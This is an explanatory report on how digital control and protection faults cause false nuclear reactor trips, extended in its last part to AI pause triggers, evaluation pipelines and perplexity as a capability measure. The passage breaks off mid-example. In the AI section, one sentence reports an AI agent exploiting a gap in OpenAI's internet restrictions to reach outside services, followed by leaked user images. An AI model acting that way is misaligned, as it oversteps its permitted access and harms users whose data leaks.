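Better denominators for failure rates are possible for some equipment. Eide (2016), in *Review and Update of I&C Component Reliability*, identified 12 US plants that used a digital protection platform called Eagle-21, with a combined 216 reactor-years from 1998 to 2015, and estimated how many modules each plant had and how often it tested them. However, Eide calculated rates only for failures that could stop the protection system from acting, and left out failures in the safe direction, the kind that causes false-signal trips.

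Even complete records from one plant would not show whether digital controls cause fewer trips than analogue ones, because trips are too rare. Suppose an analogue feedwater system trips its reactor once every 20 years on average, and its digital replacement does so once every 40. Over ten years with each system, the expected number of trips would be half a trip before the upgrade and a quarter of a trip after it. There is a 47 percent chance that the plant would have no such trips in either decade, so its records would show no difference between the systems. With 50 plants, the expected totals would be 25 trips before and 12 or 13 after. That gap is about twice the typical variation from chance, so it would be reasonably good evidence that the digital system causes fewer trips.

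The US has enough reactors for such a study, and much of the information is already public. LERs give the date of each trip and usually its cause. Researchers would also need to know which plants had digital feedwater and turbine controls, and when each plant installed them. The plants' owners must have those dates, but neither the LER database nor INPO's consistently provides the equipment data needed for the comparison.

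## Why does redundancy not always prevent these shutdowns?

Voting stops a single faulty channel from shutting the reactor down, but it does not protect against a fault that affects several channels at once. Most digital shutdowns seem to begin in control systems, many of which have no voting.

### How one fault reaches several channels

Voting compares channels, so it can only detect a fault that makes their outputs differ. At Palo Verde in 2006, all four channels received the same wrong penalty factor, so they all indicated that the core had too little margin.

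*Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Thomas and Scarola, 2018) traces common-cause failures to hardware or a design that the failed equipment shares. Shared hardware includes power supplies, controllers and data links. A failed link can pass wrong data to every controller connected to it, or flood them all with traffic. US rules do not let the redundant divisions of a safety system share hardware, which prevents many shared-hardware failures in protection systems.

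A shared design is harder to avoid than shared hardware. Four channels with separate processors, cables and power supplies may still run the same program, so any error in it is present in all four. The error has no effect until something triggers it, usually a combination of inputs and internal conditions that testers missed. Redundant channels measure the same water in the same vessel, so they tend to encounter that combination at about the same time.

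Suppose each of four redundant channels runs a program that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit counter. The counter returns to zero after 49.7 days, and the program treats the reset as a sensor failure and votes for a trip. If technicians started all four channels within the same hour after an outage, all four will vote for a trip within an hour of each other 49.7 days later. Starting the channels a week apart would space out the false signals by a week, and voting would keep the reactor running as long as someone cleared each signal promptly.

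Redundant channels often share a defect, but it rarely disables the whole system. EPRI's review of events from 1987 to 2006 included 49 in safety-related equipment. According to the NRC's 2026 study, redundant channels had the same defect in 27 of those events, but it did not disable the entire system in any of them.

### Two rates for a two-out-of-four system

Even if shared faults are a small minority, they can cause most of the false trips that get past the voting. Suppose each of four channels produces a false trip signal r times a year, at random, and technicians clear each one after a time t. Some channel goes wrong about 4r times a year. The reactor trips if any of the other three also goes wrong before the technicians clear the first signal, which has a probability of about 3rt. Independent faults therefore trip the reactor at a rate of

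4r × 3rt = 12r²t

Now suppose that a fraction b of each channel's false signals, which reliability engineers call the beta factor, comes from faults that affect all four channels at once. These shared faults cause br false signals a year in each channel. Because the signals occur in all four channels at the same time, each shared fault trips the reactor only once, so shared faults cause br trips a year.

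With invented values of r = 0.1 a year, t = 8 hours (0.00091 years) and b = 0.05, the rates are:

| Cause of the false trip | Formula | Trips a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent faults | 12r²t | 0.00011 | 9,100 years |
| One shared fault | br | 0.005 | 200 years |

Shared faults cause only 5 percent of each channel's false signals, but they cause about 46 times as many reactor trips as independent faults do. A single channel would trip the reactor once every ten years. Voting would make false trips about 900 times rarer if every fault were independent, but here it makes them only about 20 times rarer. Faster repairs would hardly help, because they reduce only the trips caused by independent faults. Adding identical channels would not help either, because a shared fault would affect those too.

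The ratio of shared to independent trips is b ÷ 12rt. With these values of r and t, shared faults cause more trips than independent ones whenever b is above about 0.0011, or about one false signal in 900.

The calculation assumes that faults occur at a constant rate, that a false signal counts as a vote until someone clears it, and that every shared fault pushes all four channels toward a trip. It also slightly overcounts independent trips, because r includes the shared faults. Excluding them raises the ratio from 46 to about 51.

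The value of r is at least plausible. The NRC's study cites a Norwegian handbook on offshore safety equipment. In that handbook, the spurious failure rates for the input, processor and output of a programmable safety system add up to about 0.07 a year. For a standard industrial PLC, the total is about 0.11 a year. These figures exclude the sensors and are based largely on manufacturers' estimates and expert judgment.

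Testing can change the result more than a modest error in r would. Suppose technicians test each of the four channels for 8 hours a month and leave it voting for a trip throughout. For 384 hours a year, a false signal from any of the other three channels would then shut the reactor down. Such shutdowns would happen about once every 76 years, more than twice as often as trips from shared faults. This effect may help explain why Quinn and colleagues found that most trips caused by protection systems happened during maintenance or testing. The problem largely disappears if technicians can make the system ignore the channel they are testing.

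### How large is the beta factor?

Section 6 of the NRC's study collects beta factors from sources including a 1998 NRC report on digital controls for emergency cooling, the Norwegian handbook, an EPRI white paper, a US Department of Energy research program and a group of Nordic studies. The last column below shows how many shared-fault trips there would be for each independent trip, using the same r and t as before.

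| Source | Beta factor | Basis | Shared trips per independent trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 NRC report | 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 | Assumed, to test the effect on the result | 9, 90 and 180 |
| Norwegian handbook, hardwired safety system | 0.03 | Expert judgment | 27 |
| Norwegian handbook, programmable safety system | 0.05 | Expert judgment | 46 |
| Norwegian handbook, standard industrial PLC | 0.07 | Expert judgment | 64 |
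| EPRI white paper | 0.05 | Pooled data, if designers follow EPRI's method | 46 |
| Department of Energy program | 0.17 and 0.21 | Calculated from assumed inputs | 155 and 195 |
| Nordic studies, identical software | 1.0 | Assumed complete dependence | 910 |

The invented value of 0.05 is in the range analysts commonly use, and shared faults dominate at every value in the table. But agreement between two or three of these sources is weak evidence, because most of the numbers are assumptions or expert judgment. The 1998 report used assumed values because suitable data from nuclear plants were not available, and according to the 2026 study, such data are still lacking.

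The evidence is weakest for software. The best-known industrial method for estimating beta, in the international safety standard IEC 61508, covers only hardware. It gives credit for measures such as keeping redundant components physically apart, which protects them from a fire but not from an error in a program they all run. According to the NRC's study, the Department of Energy program's results are hard to use in licensing because the program relies on a hypothetical range of beta factors.

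The Nordic beta factor of 1.0, much higher than the other values, applies only to software failures. If identical programs receive identical inputs, an error that appears in one channel should appear in all of them. Suppose 95 percent of a channel's false signals come from hardware faults that affect that channel alone, and 5 percent come from software errors that affect every channel. The beta factor is then 1.0 for software and 0.05 overall. Nobody knows well how often the software errors occur.

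Programs that are similar but not identical fall in between. In *Modeling of Digital I&C and Software Common Cause Failures*, Enzinna, Jockenhoevel-Barttfeld and colleagues recommend values from 0.1 to 0.001, depending on how much the programs' inputs and calculations have in common. They work for AREVA, which sells digital protection systems, and they acknowledge that these values need expert judgment because hard data are difficult to get.

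### Control systems without a vote

The calculation above applies to a protection system. A control system may have only one controller for a job, with no others to outvote it if it fails. The NRC's study notes that control systems often lack redundancy, which can let a fault spread until it affects the whole plant.

Redundancy does not always prevent these shutdowns, partly because controlling a machine is different from tripping a reactor. A trip is a yes-or-no decision, so votes from redundant channels are easy to count. A feedwater valve may need to be 62 percent open now and 64 percent open a few seconds later, and it can follow only one command at a time. Designers therefore often put one controller in charge and keep another on standby.

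A standby controller works well when the first one clearly stops. It may not take over if the first is still sending believable but wrong commands, and it cannot help if both lose the same network or power supply. In one case from a European review summarized in the NRC's study, a failed communication hub left a redundant processor unable to take over, and the turbine tripped. The demineralizer controller that failed at Browns Ferry in 2006 also had a duplicate, and the reactor lost both pump drives at the same time.

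Even a simple standby can prevent most trips caused by a controller failure. Suppose a feedwater controller with no backup fails and causes a trip 0.1 times a year, the same rate at which one protection channel gives false signals in the earlier example. That is one trip every ten years, about 20 times the rate for the whole four-channel protection system. A standby that takes over 95 percent of the time would reduce this to one trip every 200 years.

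Redundant machines can also fail together if they share a controller. Thomas and Scarola point out that safety analyses for plants with analogue controls covered, for example, one feedwater pump wrongly running at full flow. If one digital controller runs two pumps, a single hardware fault could send both to full flow. A single fault could presumably also stop both. Many plants can keep running at reduced power after losing one feedwater pump, but few could after losing all of them.

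Sharing a measurement has a similar effect. In another of Thomas and Scarola's examples, one controller calculates the average coolant temperature and sends it to the controller for the rods. If the calculation is wrong, it disturbs both the steam pressure and the reactor's power, even though neither controller's program has an error.

The rules that keep redundant safety divisions apart do not apply inside a control system. The NRC reviewed analogue control systems for shared hardware in the 1970s and early 1980s, but Thomas and Scarola describe those reviews as highly subjective because they had no specific criteria. The EPRI review found common defects in 77 of 273 digital events in non-safety equipment. Some involved shared power supplies or communication links, and some led to unplanned changes in power.

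### How likely is digital common-cause failure?

In the EPRI report *Protecting Against Digital Common-Cause Failure*, Nguyen and Torok (2010) called software common-cause failure an unsettled technical and regulatory issue, and it remains one. Vendors and the nuclear industry point out that protection equipment has operated for a long time without such a failure, while regulators and national laboratories doubt that this record can support a reliable estimate of its likelihood.

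According to Enzinna and colleagues, the main processing modules of AREVA's TELEPERM XS protection system had run for 250 million hours in more than 60 nuclear units without a software common-cause failure. Fewer than 20 individual modules had failed from hardware faults. *Risk-Informed Design* (Gibson, 2022) cites EPRI research that found no common-cause failure in the basic software of safety-certified PLCs in more than 2 billion hours of combined operation.

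The design of TELEPERM XS also gives good engineering reasons to expect few failures. The system runs the same sequence of instructions in every cycle and puts the same load on its network whether the plant is steady or disturbed, so a data storm like the one suspected at Browns Ferry should not occur. Enzinna and colleagues argue that regulators tend to assume implausible failures, such as the loss of all computerized equipment at once, and that this can hide more realistic risks. They do not propose leaving software common-cause failure out of safety studies.

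However, processor-hours overstate the experience relevant to shared faults, because a protection system contains many processors and a fault that hits them all together is one event. Sixty units running for 20 years would have about 1,200 reactor-years of experience, and the true figure is probably lower because plants installed the systems at different times. If shared software faults struck once every 200 reactor-years, AREVA should have seen up to six, so a rate that high is unlikely. At one every 2,000 reactor-years, AREVA would most likely have seen none, yet that rate is still more than four times the rate of independent false trips in the earlier example. The record therefore shows that shared software faults are rare, but not that they are rarer than the coincidences that voting is meant to guard against.

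The record also covers only part of the software. Gibson distinguishes the platform (the basic software and hardware that a vendor sells to many customers) from the application written for a particular plant and the work of integrating the two. Gibson considers the platform the most mature of the three and says each should be judged separately. The logic that tripped Vogtle's turbine and the wrong load limit at River Bend were application and configuration mistakes, so we could learn little about either from billions of hours without a platform failure. Enzinna and colleagues themselves cite a finding that about 36 percent of failures in digital systems generally came from maintenance and updates after installation.

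The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) states that most digital systems are too complex to test fully, and that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are. It still classes them as less likely than the single failures every plant must be designed to withstand, so applicants may analyze them with realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions.

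The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that a draft of this guidance pushed applicants toward assuming that common-cause failure was certain or very likely, which could skew their results. NRC staff disagreed in the *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, saying that current experience was too limited to give confidence in any estimate of the probability. Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about digital reliability in general.

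Part of the dispute is whether it makes sense to assign a probability to failures caused by design errors. According to the EPRI white paper, many engineers think it does not, because a design error causes a failure every time its trigger occurs and never otherwise. Risk analysts reply that a probability can express uncertainty about which errors exist and when their triggers will occur. The analysts' argument is stronger, since plants have to decide how much protection to buy. But the engineers are right that an average from other systems may be of little use in judging a particular new program.

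### Failing to trip and tripping for no reason

Most of this debate is about protection systems that fail to trip the reactor when they should. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure in High Safety-Significant Safety-Related Digital I&C* (2023) defines digital common-cause failure as a defect that causes a loss of function, which does not include an unneeded trip. The NRC's guidance covers both loss of function and unneeded actions, and treats an unneeded action as an event that could start a problem at a plant that was running normally.

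A failure to trip gets more attention mainly because it is much more dangerous, but also because it can stay hidden. A control fault or a false trip disturbs the plant, so operators soon notice it, while a protection channel that can no longer trip the reactor may look healthy until the next test or emergency. Thomas and Scarola explain that safety studies therefore have to consider a hidden failure together with an accident, but can usually consider a control failure on its own.

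False trips from shared faults would also add little to the total. US reactors trip about 0.44 times a year each, so another 0.005 a year would be an increase of about 1 percent. A safety analyst can reasonably ignore that increase, but it may still matter to a plant owner, who can lose two days of output from a single trip.

The models reflect these priorities. *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared an existing model of a reactor trip system with a new model of a digital system with four divisions. The estimated chance of failing to trip fell from about 4.3 to 1.3 in a million. With new models of the trip and emergency cooling controls, the estimated rate of core damage after ordinary plant disturbances fell by 46 percent. These results concern how well the plant copes once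 a disturbance has begun, not whether the digital system would cause more or fewer disturbances.

One defense against shared software errors is to add a backup trip system of a different design, so that either system can shut the reactor down. This makes a missed trip less likely, but the backup can also cause false trips. If each system caused one false trip every 200 years, the plant would have one every 100 years. Opponents of required backups raised this concern, according to Thomas and Scarola, who answer that good design can make unneeded actions by a backup very rare and that their consequences are manageable. The Nuclear Energy Institute mainly objects that diverse systems add complexity and cost and do not address some sources of common-cause failure.

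The rules are less settled on unneeded actions by control equipment. Burzynski (2020), in *Comment on FR Doc # 2020-00350*, complained that draft NRC guidance on common-cause failures that cause such actions in non-safety-related equipment lacked a clear regulatory basis.

The focus on missed trips also limits how well the published beta factors apply to false ones. The Norwegian handbook and IEC 61508 define beta as a share of dangerous failures, meaning those that could stop a safety system from acting. The share for false signals could be higher. For example, a shared software error that freezes all four processors might disable the protection system, but if each channel's watchdog timer responds by voting for a trip, the error causes a false trip instead.

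In a two-out-of-four system, a fault also has to reach only two channels to trip the reactor needlessly, but three to prevent a needed trip. The handbook multiplies beta by 2.9 when two of the four channels are enough and by 1.1 when three must fail. If false signals spread between channels in the same way as dangerous failures, the factor of 2.9 applies, and shared faults in the earlier example would trip the reactor about once every 70 years instead of once every 200.

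## What prevents these shutdowns, and does it work?

Some defenses stop a digital fault from spreading through a plant, while others try to catch it before it reaches a running reactor. None covers every way a fault can cause a shutdown. US rules are strictest for protection systems and much looser for ordinary controls, where the problems at Browns Ferry and Hatch began.

### Separating networks

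A plant can split a large network into zones so that a data storm in one zone does not reach devices in another. If 100 devices share a network and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a storm in a given year, a storm will occur about once every ten years and hit every device on the network, including both feedwater pump controllers. If the plant creates ten equal zones and puts the two controllers in different ones, each controller faces a storm about once a century. Each storm then stops only one pump, and many plants can withstand the loss of one pump.

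Separating the plant network into zones requires extra switches and cables, and makes it harder to collect data in one place. It fails if someone later joins two zones for convenience. It also doesn't prevent shutdowns caused by a controller with the wrong logic or setting.

### Limiting traffic

A firewall can cap the traffic that reaches a controller, as TVA planned at Browns Ferry. A simple cap protects the processor but may discard commands the controller needs. Suppose a controller normally receives 50 commands a second, a storm adds 9,950 useless frames a second, and the firewall lets through 1,000 frames a second at random. Only about 5 of the 50 commands will reach the controller each second.

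A firewall that accepts frames only from a short list of approved devices protects the controller from a network storm, unless an approved device is causing it. The controller should therefore also be able to run its pump without the network for a while. The firewall is one more device that can fail, and staff have to update its list whenever they add equipment.

### One-way data links

A one-way link lets data leave a system but not enter it. In an optical version, the sending end has only a light source and the receiving end has only a detector, so no software error can reverse the flow. Such a link at Hatch would have prevented the office computer from writing blank data into the control system.

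Isolation can also deprive operators of useful information. In a July 2007 draft of *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2007), their guidance on data links in safety systems, NRC staff warned that strictly separating displays could leave operators using unfamiliar ones during an accident. Displays outside the safety system might also show old or wrong values without any indication.

A one-way link still carries data out of a protection system. The NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) describes a new digital protection system with four separate, redundant divisions. Each division will send its readings over transmit-only fiber to the ordinary plant network, which will use them for control-room alarms, displays and recordings.

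This answers most of the objection. However, the receiver cannot request a lost message again, so the sender has to keep repeating its values, and displays need timestamps to show when a value is old. Operators may also need to send commands in. For this, Limerick will have a separate path that lets the ordinary control system operate individual safety pumps and valves. A priority module will override those commands whenever the protection system needs the equipment.

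### Testing before installation

Engineers can flood a spare controller with network traffic before they install the real one. A good test uses many small frames and checks whether the control calculation stays on time during the flood and recovers afterwards. The test costs much less than the $1 million a day that Weiss estimated for an unplanned shutdown. But it covers only the kinds of traffic engineers try, and a controller that handles millions of normal messages may still crash when it receives a malformed one.

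Plants can also test software updates on a copy of the system. At Hatch, the test would have needed to include both computers, the connection between them and a restart. On the office computer alone, the update would have looked normal. Keeping a full copy is expensive, and the copy becomes misleading if staff change the plant and forget to update it.

A copy also needs a realistic simulation of the plant. The turbine logic at Vogtle failed because its designers had overlooked how pressures change after a load rejection. The logic would have passed a test on a simulator that left out the same changes. The NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research* lists work on Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding dangerous interactions between parts that each work as designed. The method might catch such mistakes earlier, but the NRC is still studying how far it can rely on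 the results.

### Controlling software changes

Under a change-control process, staff list everything a change could affect, have someone else review it, choose a safe time and keep the old version ready. Browns Ferry could have avoided its trip in February 2007 by modifying the demineralizer software while the reactor was already shut down. The process has to cover settings and written procedures as well as code, because River Bend's wrong load limit came from a procedure.

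Reviews take time, and an owner may leave a known bug in place because fixing it requires so much paperwork. Reviews can also be wrong. US plants may make many changes without NRC approval if they first establish that no license amendment is needed. According to the NRC, staff at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina did such a review in 2012 before fitting programmable circuit boards in the plant's protection system. They wrongly concluded that the change needed neither a formal evaluation nor an amendment. They had not recognized that the boards' software could lead to a common-cause failure, partly because they misread industry guidance.

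### Removing single points of failure

A second controller, power supply or network switch helps only if the system can run on it alone. Susquehanna's feedwater system had two network switches, and the plant lost control of the water level when one of them locked up.

In 2009, EPRI's Robert Austin told an NRC advisory committee that plants should be very cautious about adding diverse backup systems, because the extra complexity could cause new design errors. He preferred measures that prevent design errors without adding complexity. EPRI's later guidance on common-cause failure also covers critical non-safety systems with redundant hardware, so an owner can apply it to feedwater controls without waiting for an NRC requirement.

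### Which US rules reach ordinary controls?

| Rule or guidance | Date | Does it reach non-safety controls? |
|---|---|---|
| General Design Criterion 24 (rule) | 1971 | Only where they could affect the protection system |
| Data links between divisions (guidance) | 2007, part of Regulatory Guide 1.152 since 2023 | Only where they connect to safety equipment |
| 10 CFR 73.54, on cybersecurity (rule) | 2009 | Yes, if they could cause an unplanned shutdown |
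| Digital upgrades (guidance) | 2018 | Yes |

Criterion 24 requires plants to separate protection from control. If a control component or one shared by both systems fails, the remaining protection equipment must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. This keeps control faults from disabling the reactor trip, but they can still cause a shutdown, as one did at Browns Ferry in 2006 while the protection system was intact.

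The guidance on data links deals with data storms more directly. In the July 2007 draft, the NRC recommended two processors for each safety channel, one to handle messages and the other to do the safety calculation. They exchange data through shared memory, and the safety processor always has priority. Heavy traffic can then overwhelm the message processor without delaying the safety calculation. Messages must have a fixed format, and none may command the safety processor while it is in service.

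In guidance for safety-related equipment, NRC staff told designers to consider the Browns Ferry data storm, but the pump controllers that froze there would not count as safety-related. The NRC issued the first version in September 2007 and a revision, *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2009), in March 2009. It has since closed the document and moved its contents into Regulatory Guide 1.152. Licensees may propose other acceptable methods.

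The cybersecurity rule is the broadest of the binding requirements. It covers digital systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and the equipment that supports them. In 2010 the NRC decided that it also covers other plant equipment whose failure could affect the reactor and cause an unplanned shutdown. That probably includes the types of controls involved at Browns Ferry and Hatch. The NRC's accompanying guide, Regulatory Guide 5.71 (2010, revised 2023), recommends several network layers, with data flowing only outward from the most protected ones.

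The rule is about attacks, but a barrier that stops an intruder from changing a control system's data also stops a restarting office computer from doing so. The barrier is less useful against a data storm that starts inside it. Susquehanna's data storm happened in 2012, three years after the NRC issued the rule.

The 2018 guidance, which covers both safety and non-safety changes, explains how an owner can use a "qualitative assessment" to argue that a digital change is unlikely to fail, including through common-cause failure. According to NEI, the industry and the NRC spent more than three years and held over 50 public meetings to produce guidance on these upgrades. But most plants had already installed digital turbine and feedwater controls by 2018.

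These rules may change. The NRC (2026) said in January that it was carrying out reforms under new executive orders and the ADVANCE Act, a law meant to make the agency more efficient.

### What inspectors check

In February 2024 the NRC issued a new inspection guide on digital instrumentation and control. Inspectors can use it at any operating reactor, but they don't have to. It suggests that they check whether:

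- replacing analogue equipment with digital has made a failure more likely
- the plant has considered common-cause failure when two similar devices do the same job
- staff analyzed the security effects of a change before making it
- tests resemble real use and properly challenge critical functions
- spare chips contain the right version of the software
- the plant has dealt with relevant warnings from other sites

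The last check addresses Susquehanna's failure to evaluate earlier warnings about data storms. The guide does not explicitly include a test under heavy network traffic. An inspector could ask for one under the general item on realistic tests, but plant staff might reasonably think they had satisfied that item by testing with normal traffic.

### Limerick's new protection system

The NRC approved the Limerick upgrade on 2 January 2026, more than three years after the owner, Constellation, applied. The NRC describes Limerick as the first operating US plant with permission to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one. Constellation (2026) puts the cost of the whole modernization at $167 million and plans to install the equipment in phases during refueling outages. A July 2026 letter, *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time* (2026),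 still describes the installation as a future event.

Other owners have held back. Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) attributes this to the perceived regulatory and financial risks of being first to use a new licensing process for such a critical system.

Limerick's new system should reduce one kind of false trip. The existing protection channels form two groups, and the reactor trips when at least one channel in each group signals a problem. According to Westinghouse's *Limerick Generating Station Digital Modernization Project LAR Pre-submittal Meeting* (2021), the two problems need not be the same, so a false low-water signal in one group and a false high-pressure signal in the other will shut the reactor down. Under the new logic, at least two of the four channels must report the same problem for the reactor to trip.

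Suppose there are ten kinds of trip signal, with four channels each. As in the earlier voting example, each channel gives a false signal 0.1 times a year, and each false signal lasts 8 hours. The 40 channels together will give about four false signals a year.

| | Channels that could complete the trip | Average interval between false trips |
|---|---|---|
| Old logic | 20 | 140 years |
| New logic | 3 | 910 years |

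The benefit comes entirely from treating faults in different kinds of signal separately. With only one kind of signal, the new logic would cause 50 percent more false trips from independent faults than the old logic, because faults in any two of the four channels could trip the reactor. Under the old logic, the two faulty channels had to be in different groups.

The new equipment will also test itself almost continuously, so the NRC let Constellation drop many routine manual tests. Dropping them should help prevent shutdowns, since many trips caused by protection systems have happened during testing or maintenance.

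None of this protects much against shared faults. All four divisions will run the same kind of software, and their final outputs still go to the scram valves in two groups. If a vote-counting processor freezes, its watchdog timer sends a trip signal, so a freeze in one division from each group would shut the reactor down. A division that loses both copies of a data link also defaults to the trip state for reactor trip signals. These choices are sensible for safety, but they turn some computer faults into false trips.

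Westinghouse also proposed cutting the number of transmitters for one range of water-level readings from 20 to 6. With fewer transmitters, there will be fewer failures, but each failure will affect more functions.

A broken channel also raises the risk of a shutdown. For many functions, operators must put the channel in the trip state after a set time, and a single false signal can then trip the reactor. Constellation has asked the NRC to let it base some of these time limits on calculated risk, as it could before the upgrade. Longer limits would give technicians more time for repairs.

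Constellation analyzed ten ways in which a software fault could start equipment needlessly, including a false reactor trip. The NRC agreed that none would have unacceptable consequences. The analysis doesn't show how often a false trip would happen. Constellation must also finish testing critical hardware against earthquakes, environmental conditions and electromagnetic interference before Unit 1 restarts with the new system.

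### How good is the evidence?

The table lists eight digital-related shutdowns and a defense that might have prevented each one.

| Shutdown | Possible defense |
|---|---|
| Palo Verde 3, March 2006 | A third position measurement |
| Browns Ferry 3, August 2006 | Load testing or a traffic limit |
| Browns Ferry 3, February 2007 | Changing the software during an outage |
| Hatch 2, March 2008 | A one-way link |
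| Susquehanna 2, August 2011 | Testing every channel before startup |
| Susquehanna 2, November 2012 | Load testing or a traffic limit |
| River Bend, November 2018 | An independent check of the new procedure |
| Vogtle 3, July 2023 | A more realistic simulation |

Network defenses would have helped in only three of the eight cases. The eight are well-documented events, not a random sample, but the NRC's 2026 study supports the same conclusion. It traced all 20 of its software failures to design, logic, settings or procedures, and a firewall doesn't protect against most such mistakes.

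The right defense is also easy to pick after the event. A plant with every network protection in the table could still have made River Bend's mistake, and event reports leave out the shutdowns that a defense prevented.

The absence of a recurrence after a repair is also weak evidence that the repair worked. If data storms hit a plant once every 50 years on average, it has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without one even without a repair. National figures are also inconclusive, since the digital share of event reports has risen mostly because other reports have fallen.

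The case for physical barriers is therefore strong, though it rests more on engineering than on statistics. Data cannot pass between networks that are not connected, or travel backwards through a link with no return path. Traffic limits are nearly as convincing, because engineers can test them directly. Reviews and procedures are less certain because they depend on people noticing the problem. Nobody noticed it at Shearon Harris, and at River Bend nobody noticed it for 20 months.

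Warnings alone have the worst record. The NRC told the industry about the Browns Ferry data storm in April 2007, and Susquehanna later installed a feedwater system that a data storm could disable. Load testing non-safety controllers is probably the most obvious improvement, since it is inexpensive and targets a weakness that contributed to one shutdown and probably a second.

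## Could a faulty evaluation pipeline trigger an AI pause by mistake?

Some AI companies plan to slow or halt development when a model becomes too capable for its safeguards. The conditions for doing so, called pause triggers, are agreed in advance, and many are limits on test scores. The scores come from an evaluation pipeline, the software that runs a model on tests, grades its output and computes a result. A fault in the pipeline could put a harmless model over the limit, much as a bad circuit board shut down a healthy reactor at Palo Verde. It could also keep a dangerous model under the limit.

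As of late 2026, a faulty evaluation pipeline could not pause AI development by itself, because people make the final decision under every trigger described here, whether in force or proposed. But a wrong score could lead them to pause, and it would have more influence if governments wrote thresholds into law.

### Triggers in force and triggers on paper

Many triggers for an AI pause are voluntary company rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All the policies in the review's first edition, from August 2024, used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards.

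The nearest thing to an automatic trip is a rule that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. Somebody still has to decide whether a new model advances the frontier, presumably with the help of test scores. Anthropic may therefore wait 14 days unnecessarily if the pipeline overstates the model's ability, or researchers may start using the model at once if the pipeline understates it.

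In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also proposes legislation. He calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for a slower pace instead. As Parekh (2026) summarizes the plan in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training, and capability thresholds would hold back models whose safety and security had not improved to match. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Under such a law, a wrong score could lead to a binding halt, but only if an official or tester acted on it.

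OpenAI's plan leaves more to the companies. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how smart AI gets and to have safeguards in place before each step up. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, points out that they did not explain how anyone would enforce the limits.

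Other proposals are based on how companies do their research. The think tank IFP would set thresholds for automated AI research and encourage companies that cross one to move resources elsewhere. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that auditors check how much of a company's computing goes to making models more capable. In its example, pacing cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent. This method doesn't rely on test scores, but someone has to classify every computing job correctly. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies try to cheat.

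The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic have described were decided by people, not triggered automatically by a score. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable model in September 2026. According to 凤凰网科技, which cites TechCrunch, this followed several security incidents. In one, an AI agent exploited a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to reach public chatbot services, and users' images leaked. Because the restrictions were faulty and images did leak, this pause resembles a reactor shutdown caused by a control fault more than one caused by a false signal.

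### What perplexity can and cannot detect

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the piece that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Both numbers fall as the model predicts better. A model that always assigns the right piece a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

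In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most AI methods draw on the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict text. He wants labs to use perplexity, or equivalently loss, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Another Chinese report, 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), gives OpenAI's figures as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. It calls these perplexities, but perplexity can't be below 1, so they must be losses.

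Like a water level, loss is a single number on a continuous scale, and it usually changes smoothly as models improve. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but points out that it covers only pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text. It does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

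*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan supports this with OpenAI's own models. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

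A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3, while a limit at a score of 145 would have stopped o3 but not GPT-4.5. The loss limit can stop the wrong model even when every part of the pipeline works, because a correctly measured loss can still be a poor measure of capability.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Among reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (range 35 to 75 percent). On that estimate, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models, especially if a cap pushes labs to put all their effort into training after pretraining.

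Perplexity can even favor the less accurate of two models, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Model A is right 90 percent of the time but gives its chosen answer a probability of only 0.6. Model B is right 80 percent of the time and gives its answer a probability of 0.8. Their perplexities are:

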